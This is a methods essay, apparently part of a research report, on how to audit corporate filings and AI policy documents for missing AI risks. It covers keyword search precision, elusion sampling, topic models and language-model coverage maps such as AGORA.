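For 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business, and only 7%, about 500 companies, mentioned it as part of their business but not as a risk. The lack of any AI risk disclosure from these 500 is the most informative in the data because they told investors that they use or sell AI.

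The researchers read a random sample of 385 matches and found two that did not refer to AI. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 98.78% of all matches referred to AI. That figure seems to come from an approximation that works poorly when there are so few errors. An exact calculation gives about 98.1%, which is still high.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not check the filings their search rejected, so its recall is unknown. They acknowledge this and call their counts probably "slightly conservative", but "slightly" is a guess. A company that warned about "large language models", "neural networks" or "automated decisions" and used none of the 17 terms would be counted as not mentioning AI risk. The effect on the 2024 figure is probably modest. If 6% of the companies without a hit in Item 1A had discussed AI risk in other words, the true share would be 46% instead of 43%.

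The trend is harder to judge because some companies that wrote about "algorithms" or "predictive analytics" in 2020 may have switched to "AI" after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The search would then have missed a larger share of relevant disclosures in 2020 than in 2024. This might explain part of the tenfold increase, but hardly all of it. Jaworski and Sutton's count of UK annual reports, which also began with a keyword search, has the same weakness.

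### The risks that 50 companies did not mention

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read the sentences about AI in 50 companies' filings for 2024. They chose 20 companies at random, the 10 largest listed US technology companies, and 20 at random from those that mentioned AI in Item 1A for the first time that year and did not mention it as part of their business. They collected 495 sentences and kept 444 after removing headings and vague remarks such as "we use AI".

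Two researchers independently marked each sentence as describing a legal, competitive, reputational or societal risk, or several of these. They agreed on 90% of sentences for legal risk, 82% for competitive, 95.5% for reputational and 93% for societal. Two people can agree by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of sentences on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.80 for legal risk, 0.60 for competitive, 0.75 for reputational and 0.82 for societal. Reputational risk had the highest raw agreement but a lower kappa than legal or societal risk, because few sentences mention it. Two people who answered "no" almost every time would agree on about 82% of sentences even without reading them.

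The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risk, 8 on competitive risk, 5 on societal risk and 2 on reputational risk. The researchers sorted the societal risk sentences using the MIT AI Risk Initiative's list of risks. The most common subject was outsiders misusing AI, mainly for cyberattacks. The researchers found nothing on environmental harm, job losses from AI, dangerous capabilities, failures that arise when AI systems interact, or the pollution of public information by AI-generated content.

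These absences are less certain than they look because the researchers read only sentences that contained one of their terms, plus neighbouring text when they needed context. If a company described its data centres' electricity demand in a paragraph that didn't mention AI, the researchers would not have coded it as an environmental harm of AI.

The categories also affect what appears to be missing. The MIT list puts weapons development under malicious use, so a warning that terrorists might use AI to design a weapon would not count as a mention of dangerous capabilities. The researchers report no sentences on job displacement, but their breakdown shows one company under "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", which is close to the same subject.

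### What counts as a correct hit

Another study of US companies found that a keyword search was much less precise than 99%. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026), a working paper from Southern Methodist University, covers 185,551 corporate documents, most of them from 6,934 public companies between 2015 and 2025. The researchers sorted the documents into those with a substantiated claim about the company's own AI, those with only a weak one, and those with no valid claim. They then compared the results with human judgements on a sample. Precision was 0.493 when they treated every keyword hit as a substantiated claim and 0.940 when they applied their full set of rules.

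The two studies differ mainly in what they count as a correct hit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted a matched word as correct if it referred to artificial intelligence. The working paper counts it only if the company has made a substantiated claim about its own AI. For example, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote a sentence from Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, which expects more cyberattacks as attackers adopt tools that include AI. This is a correct hit in the first study but would be a false hit in the second, because it describes the attackers' AI. If 99 of 100 hits concern AI and 49 of them support a claim about the company itself, the same search has a precision of 99% or 49%, depending on the definition. The comparison between the studies is rough, because they also used different documents and sampled them differently.

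An auditor should write down what counts as a correct hit before checking any. In an audit of whether companies describe their own handling of AI risk, a company whose only hit is a mention of hackers still belongs on the silent list. The working paper reports that the share of companies with a keyword hit exceeded the share with a substantiated claim by a median of 21.3 percentage points, which would be about 85 companies out of 400.

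False hits also changed over time. In the early years, most were unrelated acronyms and other accidental matches, which a computer can filter out fairly easily. Later, most were passages about AI in general or about other organisations, which someone has to read and understand to rule out. A search's precision on documents from 2016 is therefore a poor guide to its precision on documents from 2025.

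The researchers also tested whether either measure was associated with AI patents published later. Earlier claims about the company's own AI, the stricter measure, were associated with later patents, while raw keyword counts had no detectable association. This is weak evidence that the stricter measure is closer to what companies do. It fitted the patent record better than keyword counts among the companies used to estimate the model, but it predicted patents no better for other companies.

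Vague early statements did not reliably predict substantiated claims either. Of the companies that made a substantiated claim, 77% had not made a weak one first, so an auditor who found no early talk of AI plans could not safely conclude that no substantiated claim would follow.

### Renamed terms

Even a good list of search terms can fail as soon as someone renames the subject. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley's alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that the new term covers what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. The order does not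 change existing laws, regulations or contracts.

Suppose an agency publishes 50 documents about AI in 2025 and 50 in 2027, and 30 of the later ones use only a new name for it. An auditor searching for the 2025 terms would find only 20 of the later documents and report a 60% fall in attention to AI, even though the agency published just as many documents about it.

The change in wording is also uneven, which makes it harder to correct for. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order gives agencies no deadline for switching. A State Department cable applied the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). In December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand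 causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both names on agency websites. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

Checking only whether a document contains any listed term works fairly well on mixed pages like this one, but counting mentions does not. Comparing how often federal and Californian documents use "AI" would now mostly measure their compliance with two different orders.

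Adding the new terms produces new false hits. Most AI developers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. When Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, the term does not cover today's chatbots. "SI" is a worse search term because it is also the standard abbreviation for the International System of Units. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards for the US government, is also the country's measurement laboratory and uses that abbreviation frequently. An auditor could count "SI" only in federal documents that were issued after the order and also spell out "Super Intelligence", and then check a new sample of hits.

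King and colleagues describe similar changes of wording in political debate, such as from "gay marriage" to "marriage equality". They warn that people who adopt a new term often hold different opinions from those who keep the old one, so an incomplete list of search terms produces a biased sample as well as a smaller one. This could also happen with "Super Intelligence", since Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

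### Deleted terms

Searching one document cannot show whether a missing term was deleted or never used, so the auditor also needs earlier versions. The SEC's public database keeps old 10-Ks, but for web pages the auditor has to save copies or rely on a web archive. Software can then split both versions into sentences, compare each old sentence with the new ones, and list the old sentences that have no close match.

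| 2026 policy | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| "The review board tests every SI system before use." | Renamed the subject |
| "The review board tests every system before use." | Deleted the term but kept a rule that covers AI |
| No similar sentence | Deleted the passage |
| No similar sentence, and none in 2025 either | Never wrote about it |

An AI-only search of the 2026 policy gives the same result in all four cases, but only the third and fourth are silences. The third is more telling because the agency's staff certainly knew about the subject when they wrote the earlier version, so McGrew's first doubt, whether the author noticed, doesn't apply. The auditor still doesn't know why the staff removed the passage. They may have stopped the tests, moved the rule to another document or shortened the policy, so the auditor should look for the passage elsewhere and then ask them.

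### Reading the rejects

Suppose the auditor now searches the 400 annual reports for any discussion of AI risk, not only descriptions of a process for managing it. The search finds a listed term in 160 reports, and reading them confirms that they all discuss AI risk. The other 240 contain no listed term. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

The auditor then draws an elusion sample, which is a random sample of the documents that the search rejected, and reads it in full. Lawyers use the same check when they search company records for evidence. Of 100 reports in the sample, 6 discuss AI risk in other words, such as "automated underwriting". If the rest of the pile is similar, the search missed about 14 reports:

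240 × 6/100 = 14.4

A different random sample might have contained 4 or 9 such reports, so the estimate needs a range. If only 7 of the 240 rejected reports discussed AI risk, a sample of 100 would include 6 or more of them only about 2% of the time. If 27 did, a sample would include 6 or fewer about 2% of the time. The 95% range is the totals in between, 8 to 26. The search's recall was therefore about 92% (160/174), and plausibly between 86% and 95%.

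The sample is enough for the auditor to publish a percentage. About 226 of the 400 reports, or 57%, don't discuss AI risk, with a range of 54% to 58%. The auditor has confirmed 94 of these by reading them, but about 8 of the 140 unread reports probably do discuss AI risk, and nobody knows which. The auditor should therefore read all 140 before publishing a list that names any of their companies.

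The six misses also provide new search terms. The auditor should test the longer list on a fresh sample. Testing it on the old sample would overstate how well the list works, because some of the terms came from that sample.

Sometimes the sample contains no misses at all. This doesn't mean that the search missed nothing, and the rule of three gives a limit on how much it could have missed. If a share *p* of the rejected reports discuss the subject, the chance that *n* random reports are all silent is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

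*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With no misses in 100 reports, the auditor can be 95% confident that the search missed at most 3% of the pile, or about 7 of the 240. The rule assumes that the pile is much larger than the sample, but here the auditor has read 100 of the 240, and an exact calculation lowers the limit to 5. The rule's limit rises to 10% for a sample of 30 with no misses and falls to 1% for a sample of 300.

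About 4,000 companies did not mention AI in Item 1A for 2024. If Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had read 300 of those companies' risk sections and found no discussion of AI risk, they could have said that their search missed at most about 40 companies. A sample of 300 would have been manageable, since they already had two people labelling 444 sentences, though whole risk sections take longer to read.

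The rule of three also limits the conclusions that the 50 filings can support. None of the 20 companies in the random group mentioned environmental harm from AI, but with a sample that small, up to 14% of the roughly 3,000 companies with AI in their risk factors, or about 400, could still have mentioned it.

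## Finding missing subjects with topic models

An elusion sample shows what a list of search terms missed, but only on subjects the auditor thought to search for. A topic model needs no list. It uses statistics to group words that occur together into topics and to estimate how much of each document belongs to each topic. Researchers have run topic models on national AI strategies, EU legislation and US bills. Because of how these models work, the documents may discuss job losses even if none of a model's twenty topics is about them.

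### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the model that many researchers still start with, usually shortened to LDA. It rests on an imaginary author who writes a document in three steps:

1. The author decides how much of the document to give each topic, such as 50% to research, 30% to skills and 20% to regulation.
2. For each word, the author picks a topic at random, in proportion to those shares.
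3. The author then picks a word at random from that topic. Each topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, so "audit" might have a probability of 2% under regulation and 0.1% under research.

People don't write by drawing words at random from topics, and text produced that way would be gibberish because LDA ignores word order. But a computer can work backwards from the documents alone to estimate the topic shares and word probabilities that would have made them likely.

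A common way to fit a topic model is Gibbs sampling. The program first assigns every word to a random topic. It then reassigns the words one at a time, favouring topics that are already common in the document and where that word is already common. Suppose a strategy has 300 words in the regulation topic and 100 in the research topic, and the program reaches the word "audit", which makes up 2% of the regulation topic and 0.1% of the research topic. Regulation scores 300 × 0.02 = 6 and research scores 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the program picks regulation with a probability of about 98% (6/6.1). After many passes the assignments settle down, and the program counts them.

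The researcher has to choose the number of topics. Three topics give broad themes, while 200 give narrow ones, along with some jumbles of unrelated words. *A new evaluation framework for topic modeling algorithms based on synthetic corpora* (2019) tested LDA on artificial documents with known topics and found that choosing too many or too few usually made it less accurate. With real documents, nobody knows the right number. Statistical scores can suggest one, but researchers often choose a different number that gives topics they can understand.

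A person also has to name the topics, because the program produces only lists of words. People usually read the most probable words, look at the documents where the topic is strongest, and write a label. *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models* (Korenčić, Ristov and colleagues, 2020) gives the label "Climate Change" to a topic whose top words begin "climate, warming, global, scientist". The label can leave out a subject that comes thirtieth in such a list, even though the program found it.

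### What structural topic models and BERTopic change

Like LDA, a structural topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, but it lets each topic's share depend on facts about the document, such as its country or year. A researcher could use one to estimate, for example, that regulation takes up 20% of a typical strategy from 2019 and 35% of one from 2023, with a margin of error for the difference. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study that used a structural topic model to compare Chinese, EU and US AI policies and found significant differences in priorities.

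BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst introduced in *BERTopic* (2022), works differently. A language model first turns each document into an embedding, which here represents the meaning of a whole text instead of a single word. The program then shortens the embeddings, groups documents with similar ones into clusters, and picks the words that best describe each cluster. It scores a word by

*f* × log(1 + *A*/*F*)

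where *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, *F* is the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words in a cluster. Suppose *A* is 1,000. If "emissions" occurs 20 times in a cluster and 25 times overall, it scores about 74. If "system" occurs 60 times in the cluster and 6,000 times overall, it scores about 9, so "emissions" describes the cluster better.

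Because embeddings represent meaning, BERTopic can group passages that discuss the same subject in different words. But *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) notes that BERTopic puts each document in a single cluster, whereas LDA and structural topic models divide it among several topics. Researchers therefore often split long documents into sentences or short passages first. BERTopic labels passages that fit no cluster as outliers and numbers them −1. *Bidirectional Topic Matching* (2024) uses these outliers to look for themes that appear in only one of two collections.

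### Why a missing topic is weak evidence

LDA never gives a topic a share of exactly zero. The program adds a small smoothing value, α, to every count, so the estimated share of a topic in a document is

share = (*n* + α) / (*N* + *K*α)

where *n* is the number of words in the document that the program assigned to the topic, *N* is the length of the document and *K* is the number of topics. With 20 topics and a smoothing value of 0.1, a topic that a 5,000-word document doesn't use at all still gets 0.1/5,002, or about 0.00002.

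An auditor using a topic model needs a cut-off below which a topic counts as absent, and no cut-off works well for short passages. A 40-word passage on job losses in a 40,000-word strategy is 0.1% of the text. With a cut-off of 1%, the topic would count as absent even if the model assigned all 40 words correctly. With a cut-off of 0.05%, or 20 words, it would count as present, but it would also count as present in a strategy of the same length where 20 stray uses of "workers" and "employment" were assigned to that topic.

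This assumes the model has a topic for job losses, and it probably doesn't. If each of 31 strategies of that length contained such a passage, the passages would total 1,240 words out of 1.24 million. With 20 topics, the average topic covers 62,000 words. The model fits the text better by using its topics for subjects that fill many pages, so the 1,240 words end up in a neighbouring topic, perhaps one on skills. The auditor then reads "training", "education" and "talent" at the top of the list and sees no sign of job losses.

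Korenčić and colleagues measured how many subjects go missing in this way. They used 24,532 US political news texts in which earlier researchers had found 133 topics. They built ten models of each of several types and counted how many of the 133 topics had a match. They also split the topics into four groups by the number of texts that contained them. The table shows some of the results. Non-negative matrix factorisation is an older method that splits a table of word counts into two smaller tables. The Pitman–Yor model sets the number of topics from the data.

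| Model | Smallest quarter of topics found | Largest quarter found | All topics found | Chance that an unmatched subject is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, 50 topics | 0% | 40% | 14% | 54% |
| LDA, 200 topics | 34% | 49% | 47% | 65% |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation, 200 topics | 50% | 40% | 54% | 68% |
| Pitman–Yor | 65% | 56% | 64% | 74% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it, assuming that a subject was equally likely to be present or absent before anyone ran the model, and that the model never produces a topic for an absent subject. For LDA with 50 topics, a missing topic raises the chance that the subject is absent from 50% to only 54% (1/1.86). For the smallest topics, it doesn't raise that chance at all. One of the small topics in this collection was the war in Yemen.

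Real audits may do worse, because the 133 topics came from earlier topic models and so were all subjects that a model could find. On a second collection, 5,994 texts about microbes, the best model found 44% of the known topics and LDA with 200 topics found 16%. In the news texts, LDA with 200 topics found 62% of the concrete topics, such as people, countries and events, but only 32% of the abstract ones. Many AI risks are abstract, including the concentration of power and the loss of human control.

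BERTopic can give a document a true zero for a topic, since the document may have no sentence in that cluster. But by default a cluster needs at least ten sentences. A 40-word passage is about two sentences, so it can't form a cluster unless other documents in the same run contain similar sentences. Otherwise, it will join a neighbouring cluster or be labelled an outlier. An auditor looking for missing subjects should read a random sample of the outliers, just as with the reports that a keyword search rejected.

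### What topic models have found in AI policy

A study of 31 national AI strategies published between 2017 and 2021 provides the clearest comparison of LDA with human reading. The researchers coded the strategies by hand and also ran LDA on them, after deleting country names and very common words such as "AI" and "strategy". They used four statistical scores to help choose the number of topics, but settled on three topics because larger numbers were harder to interpret. They named the topics control, development and promotion, which made up 39%, 32% and 28% of the text. Control made up more than 70% of the text in the strategies of six countries, including Germany and Denmark, and development made up more than 70% in those of Japan, South Korea and Russia.

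The researchers also report that all three themes are present in every strategy. LDA guarantees that result, because smoothing gives every topic a share of every document. The hand coding, however, showed that all 31 strategies discussed skills and talent, but only eight discussed national security and seven discussed international cooperation. Because the researchers counted national security as part of control, a strategy could devote 70% of its text to control and never mention national security.

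A 2020 assessment of AI policy documents from 25 countries supplemented its topic model with a reverse topic search, which starts from a chosen subject rather than one the model produces, and a count of how often each document mentioned eleven ethical principles. It found differences between geographical and cultural groups of countries. Counts from a fixed list are better than topic shares for finding gaps, because a count can be zero and readers can check it against the text.

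Golpayegani and colleagues studied eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025, including the AI Act. Eight documents are too few for an ordinary topic model, so the researchers treated each sentence as a document and ran BERTopic on each text separately. They adjusted the settings until every text produced at least three topics. This gave them 227 clusters, from which they drew 100 themes. About 14% of the clusters, or roughly 32, made too little sense to label, so any subject that appeared only in those clusters is missing from the list of themes.

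Their main finding is that EU documents moved from ethical principles to enforcement, while attention to environmental impacts and the future of work faded after the AI Act. The choice of documents probably explains part of this decline. The earlier texts include broad recommendations on policy and investment, while two of the later ones are guidelines on prohibited uses of AI and on general-purpose models, whose writers had little reason to discuss jobs. The Act does address the environment, by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption.

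A legal researcher on the team also coded two of the eight documents by hand, finding 59 themes in the AI Act and 52 in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. BERTopic found 47 and 27. The two methods used different labels, so the gaps are not exact counts of what BERTopic missed. Still, hand coding found almost twice as many themes in the guidelines.

Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, extended the work to 13 documents by adding texts from the OECD, G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. BERTopic, again run on each document separately, gave 100 topic labels for the EU texts and 58 for the others, with 26 in common, so there were 132 different labels. Hand coding six of the documents gave 75 concepts, and merging these with the topic labels gave 157. About 25 of the hand-coded concepts, or a third, therefore seem to have had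 no match among the topics, even though the hand coder read fewer than half of the documents.

They also concluded that the environmental impact of AI was underrepresented, especially in recent EU documents. The comparison with the non-EU texts supports this claim about emphasis, since sustainable development was among the most common topics there.

Topic models can miss short provisions in long US bills. To reduce this problem, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, cut 91 policies, most of them American, into 200-word passages that overlapped by 50 words. They sorted the policies into five areas, including antitrust and national security, and replaced BERTopic's usual clustering with a method that produces exactly ten topics per area. The topics broadly matched the items on which the team planned to score policies. Most policies served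 several goals at once, and the same overlap appeared in 883 further documents from AGORA.

Fixing the number of topics at ten makes the areas easy to compare, but this kind of clustering assigns every passage to a cluster, so there are no outliers to read. The size of a topic was also a poor guide to its importance. Incident response made up only about 7% of the topic weight in the safety policies, but the team gave incident reporting 15% of the safety score because the experts they interviewed strongly supported it.

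Carvão and colleagues also scored how closely each policy resembled a written description of each goal. Most scores fell between 40 and 65 on a scale of 0 to 100, and none came close to zero. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, scored about 50 on antitrust and 39 on industrial policy. A reader can't tell from a score of 39 whether the Act mentions industrial policy briefly or never. Carvão and colleagues add that the scores measure whether a subject is present, and don't distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it or grants an exemption.

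### Checking a topic model

Researchers most often check topic models with a coherence score, which measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large body of text. The standard version, for a pair of words *a* and *b*, is

log[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] / −log *P*(*a*, *b*)

where *P*(*a*) is the share of short stretches of text that contain *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always occur together. If "energy" appears in 2% of stretches, "carbon" in 1% and both in 0.5%, the score is about 0.61.

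Developers adopted coherence scores after the usual test of a topic model, how well it predicts unseen text, proved a poor guide to whether its topics made sense to people. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) showed people a topic's top words plus one intruder from another topic and asked them to spot the intruder, which should be easy if the topic makes sense. People tended to find the intruder less often in topics from models that were better at predicting unseen text.

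Later work found similar problems with coherence scores. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, compared LDA with two newer models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with at least 15 people judging each topic. One of the newer models had clearly the highest coherence score. People found the intruders in its topics more easily but rated LDA's topics higher. Even the best automated scores showed a significant difference about a fifth of the time when the human judgements showed none. Hoyle and colleagues also reviewed 40 papers that proposed new topic models and found that none had tested coherence systematically on people.

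Coherence scores cover only the topics a model produces, which is a more basic problem for an auditor looking for gaps. A model could produce 20 clear topics and still miss job losses. Korenčić and colleagues found that the correlation between coherence and the discovery of known topics ranged from −0.16 to 0.50, depending on the measure and the collection.

Rerunning the model is another common check. LDA starts from random assignments, so two runs on the same documents can produce different topics. *LDAPrototype* provides a method for selecting the most typical of many runs. *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora* (2018) found that removing a small fraction of the documents changed LDA's topics considerably, which is another reason to log missing and unreadable files. A topic that appears in only two of ten runs is too unstable to report, but a subject missing from all ten may still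 be in the documents. In Korenčić and colleagues' test, the results of LDA models with 50 topics were almost perfectly consistent for the smallest quarter of news topics because the models found practically none of them.

The most useful check for an auditor is planting passages on a subject and checking whether a matching topic appears. The auditor could write ten differently worded 40-word passages on job losses, insert each into a different one of the 31 strategies, and run the model again. If no topic on job losses appears, the auditor lengthens the passages to 200 words, then to 1,000. If the topic appears only at 1,000 words, its absence from the original run is some evidence that the strategies don't discuss job losses at that length, but no evidence that they lack a paragraph or two on the subject. The 1,000-word threshold applies only to job losses and those model settings, so the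 auditor would have to repeat the test for other risks.

Seed words, unlike planted passages, are terms given to the model to steer it towards a chosen subject. They can create a topic that the documents barely support. *Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics* (2025) tested several seeded models on artificial data with 7 rare topics and 13 common ones. Three of them mostly inserted the seed words directly into their topics, which made the topics hard to interpret. An auditor who seeds a model with "job losses" and gets a topic headed by "job losses" should read the passages behind it before concluding that the documents discuss the subject.

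### Comparing emphasis

Topic models work best for subjects that take up many pages, so they are well suited to comparing how much space documents give to large themes. More than 70% of the text in Germany's strategy is about control, while more than 70% in Japan's is about development, a gap far too large for smoothing to explain. A structural topic model can test whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce, or whether attention to regulation rose after a certain year. These comparisons require a single model for all the documents, because topics from separate runs may not match.

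Topic models can also save reading time. An auditor with 1,000 policies can sort them by how much of each the model assigns to a regulation topic and read the highest ones first, or look through a topic's top words for search terms nobody had thought of. If the auditor can already name the subject, checking every passage against a fixed list of risks works better, because it can find subjects that take up too few pages to form their own topic.

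## Checking documents against a fixed list of risks with language models

A coverage map is a table with a row for each document and a column for each risk on a fixed list. Each cell records whether the document addresses the risk, and auditors treat empty cells as possible gaps. Hung and colleagues examined 684 federal documents for 24 risks, which makes 16,416 cells, too many for most teams to fill in by hand. Researchers therefore have a language model fill in the table, giving it the text, a definition of each risk and a rule for what counts as addressing it.

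A language model can find a 40-word passage on job losses that a topic model would probably fold into a larger theme. It can also recognise that "automated underwriting" refers to AI, which a keyword search would miss. But its wrong answers look the same as its right ones, so the reliability of an empty cell in the map depends on how the auditor designed the map and who checked it.

### Designing the map

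The list determines which gaps a map can show. The 24 risks come from *The AI risk repository* (2024), which drew on 74 documents that named 1,725 risk categories and subcategories. Fifty-nine of the documents were journal articles, conference papers or preprints, and all but five dated from after 2020. The list is a good summary of what recent researchers worry about, but governments may worry about other things. Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* instead used language models to draw categories from the national AI strategies of 86 countries, and had people check the results. Sovereignty and dependence on foreign countries came up mostly in the strategies of lower-income and middle-power states. The 24 risks don't include reliance on foreign AI suppliers, so a strategy with ten pages on the subject could still look almost empty on the map.

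Each risk then needs a rule for deciding whether a document covers it. In the AGORA map, a document that describes governance structures counts as covering "governance failure", meaning oversight that fails to keep up with AI, only if it explains how those structures might fail. The form of the question matters too. When the AI company Imbue used a model to analyze a large set of comments on AI policy, it found that yes-or-no questions gave more reliable answers than asking what concerns people had raised.

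The auditor also chooses whether the model rates whole documents, as in the AGORA map, or passages. Saeri and colleagues searched company documents for 165 terms, extracted up to 2,000 characters around each match and merged neighbouring matches, producing 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2 then classified each passage by whether it acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which of the 24 risks it acknowledged.

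A model is less likely to overlook a sentence in a short passage than in a long report, but checking many passages gives it more chances to label a company wrongly. There were about 35 passages per company. If a model wrongly finds discrimination in 1% of passages, and its errors are independent, a company whose 35 passages never mention discrimination has a 30% chance of at least one false label (1 − 0.99³⁵). Misses mostly affect companies that mention a risk in only one passage. A model that catches 80% of relevant passages has a 99% chance of catching at least one when a company has three, but only an 80% chance when it has one.

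Requiring evidence makes false labels easy to remove. GPT-5.2 had to quote the words behind each label. In a document from the chipmaker Intel, it quoted a warning about biased training data as evidence of discrimination and one about phishing emails as evidence of fraud. A program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the document, and a person can then judge the label quickly. When the model finds no mention of a risk, there is no quote to check, so an auditor could ask it to return the closest passage anyway.

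To test the labels, Saeri and colleagues had people independently code 500 of the passages. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, Cohen's kappa was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. On which risks it acknowledged, they measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either used. If one coder chooses discrimination and fraud and the other only discrimination, the similarity is 1/2. The averages were 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person, and 0.48 to 0.64 between two people. The model therefore agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with each other, though they often disagreed.

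A reviewer then checked the model's labels for every company and risk against the original documents and made the final decision. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a related project, likewise found language models more useful for suggesting categories than for finding relevant text, because people reviewed every suggested category. This kind of review is good at removing false labels but much worse at finding missed ones, because the reviewer has no reason to look at a passage that the model left unlabelled.

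### The AGORA map

Before classifying the more than 950 documents then in AGORA, Mylius and colleagues had five language models and six human reviewers rate the same six documents from several US jurisdictions. They compared the models on cost and agreement with the reviewers, and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to CSET, the most covered risks in the full set were governance failure, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, and the devaluation of human effort, which includes AI-generated work displacing human art and writing.

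In April 2026, Mylius and colleagues replaced their five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one. Documents now score 1 if they don't mention a risk, 2 if they mention it in no more than a few sentences, and 3 if they describe specific measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph. They also changed the prompts to make the model less overconfident and extended the map to more than 1,000 documents. The three least covered risks stayed the same. The table shows some of Hung and colleagues' counts for federal documents.

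| Risk | Documents scoring 2 or 3 (of 684) | Documents scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
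| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 |

The threshold for "covered" changes the result. An auditor could report that 51% of the documents fail to cover security vulnerabilities if a score of 2 counts as coverage, or 89% if it doesn't. Toxic content and environmental harm have the same figure in the middle column, but 17 documents set out measures against toxic content and only two against environmental harm.

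The figure for governance failure is unreliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model interpreted the category too poorly to support the conclusion that it is among the most covered. It also reports that the model tended to count governance-related language as coverage, despite the coding rule against this. Almost every law contains such language, so the error probably affects a large share of the archive.

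Hung and colleagues' appendix also has two definitions swapped. It lists 160 documents under fraud, beside the definition of cyberattacks and weapons, and 112 under cyberattacks, beside the definition of fraud. Going by the numbering in the MIT list, the 160 are probably about cyberattacks and weapons. Hung and colleagues point out that only 20% of the fraud documents mention finance, although experts rated the sector extremely vulnerable to fraud. If the labels are swapped, the 20% is for documents about cyberattacks and weapons, and so few mentions of finance would be less surprising there.

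The documents vary widely in scope. One is a single section of a bill on flood forecasting. The section creates a research fellowship and names AI as a possible research priority. We learn nothing from its omission of AI welfare, but that omission adds as much to the absence rate as one from a major executive order. A fairer rate would include only documents whose authors had some reason to discuss the risk, such as those that regulate AI developers.

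### What a test on six documents can establish

Six documents are enough to expose a confusing definition or a model that can't do the task, and using six reviewers shows how much people agree with one another. But six documents are too few to measure accuracy for each risk. For example, if all six discussed security vulnerabilities, a model that finds only 61% of such documents would still identify all six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

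The test is least informative about the rarest risks, which produce the most striking findings. If only nine of the 684 federal documents mention multi-agent risks, six documents picked at random have a 92% chance of containing none that do. The test then could not show whether the model can recognise the subject. Choosing the best of five models on the same six documents also makes the winner look better than it is, because part of its lead may be luck.

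An auditor could learn much more by reading a random 100 of the 675 documents that the model marked as not mentioning multi-agent risks. If none of the 100 mentioned them, the auditor could be 95% confident that the model had missed at most 18 documents. Adding the nine that the model found gives at most 27, or 4% of the total, so the finding that federal documents rarely mention multi-agent risks would still hold. The claim that no document mentions AI welfare is less secure, because even if the same check found no mentions, up to 18 documents could still contain one.

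AGORA's thematic tags allow a partial check that takes less work. Analysts and annotators wrote the tags, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the archive. Where the tags overlap with the 24 risks, an auditor could compare them with the model's labels and read the documents where the two disagree. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its systematic validation study is still under way and that it is using spot checks to correct the tool in the meantime.

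### Gaps that come from the list

The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 instruments against 29 risk subcategories and reports an average of 0.64 out of 3. A mention earns 1, specific provisions earn 2, and provisions backed by enforcement earn 3. Eleven of the subcategories scored close to zero across all 21 instruments, which the post presents as critical gaps.

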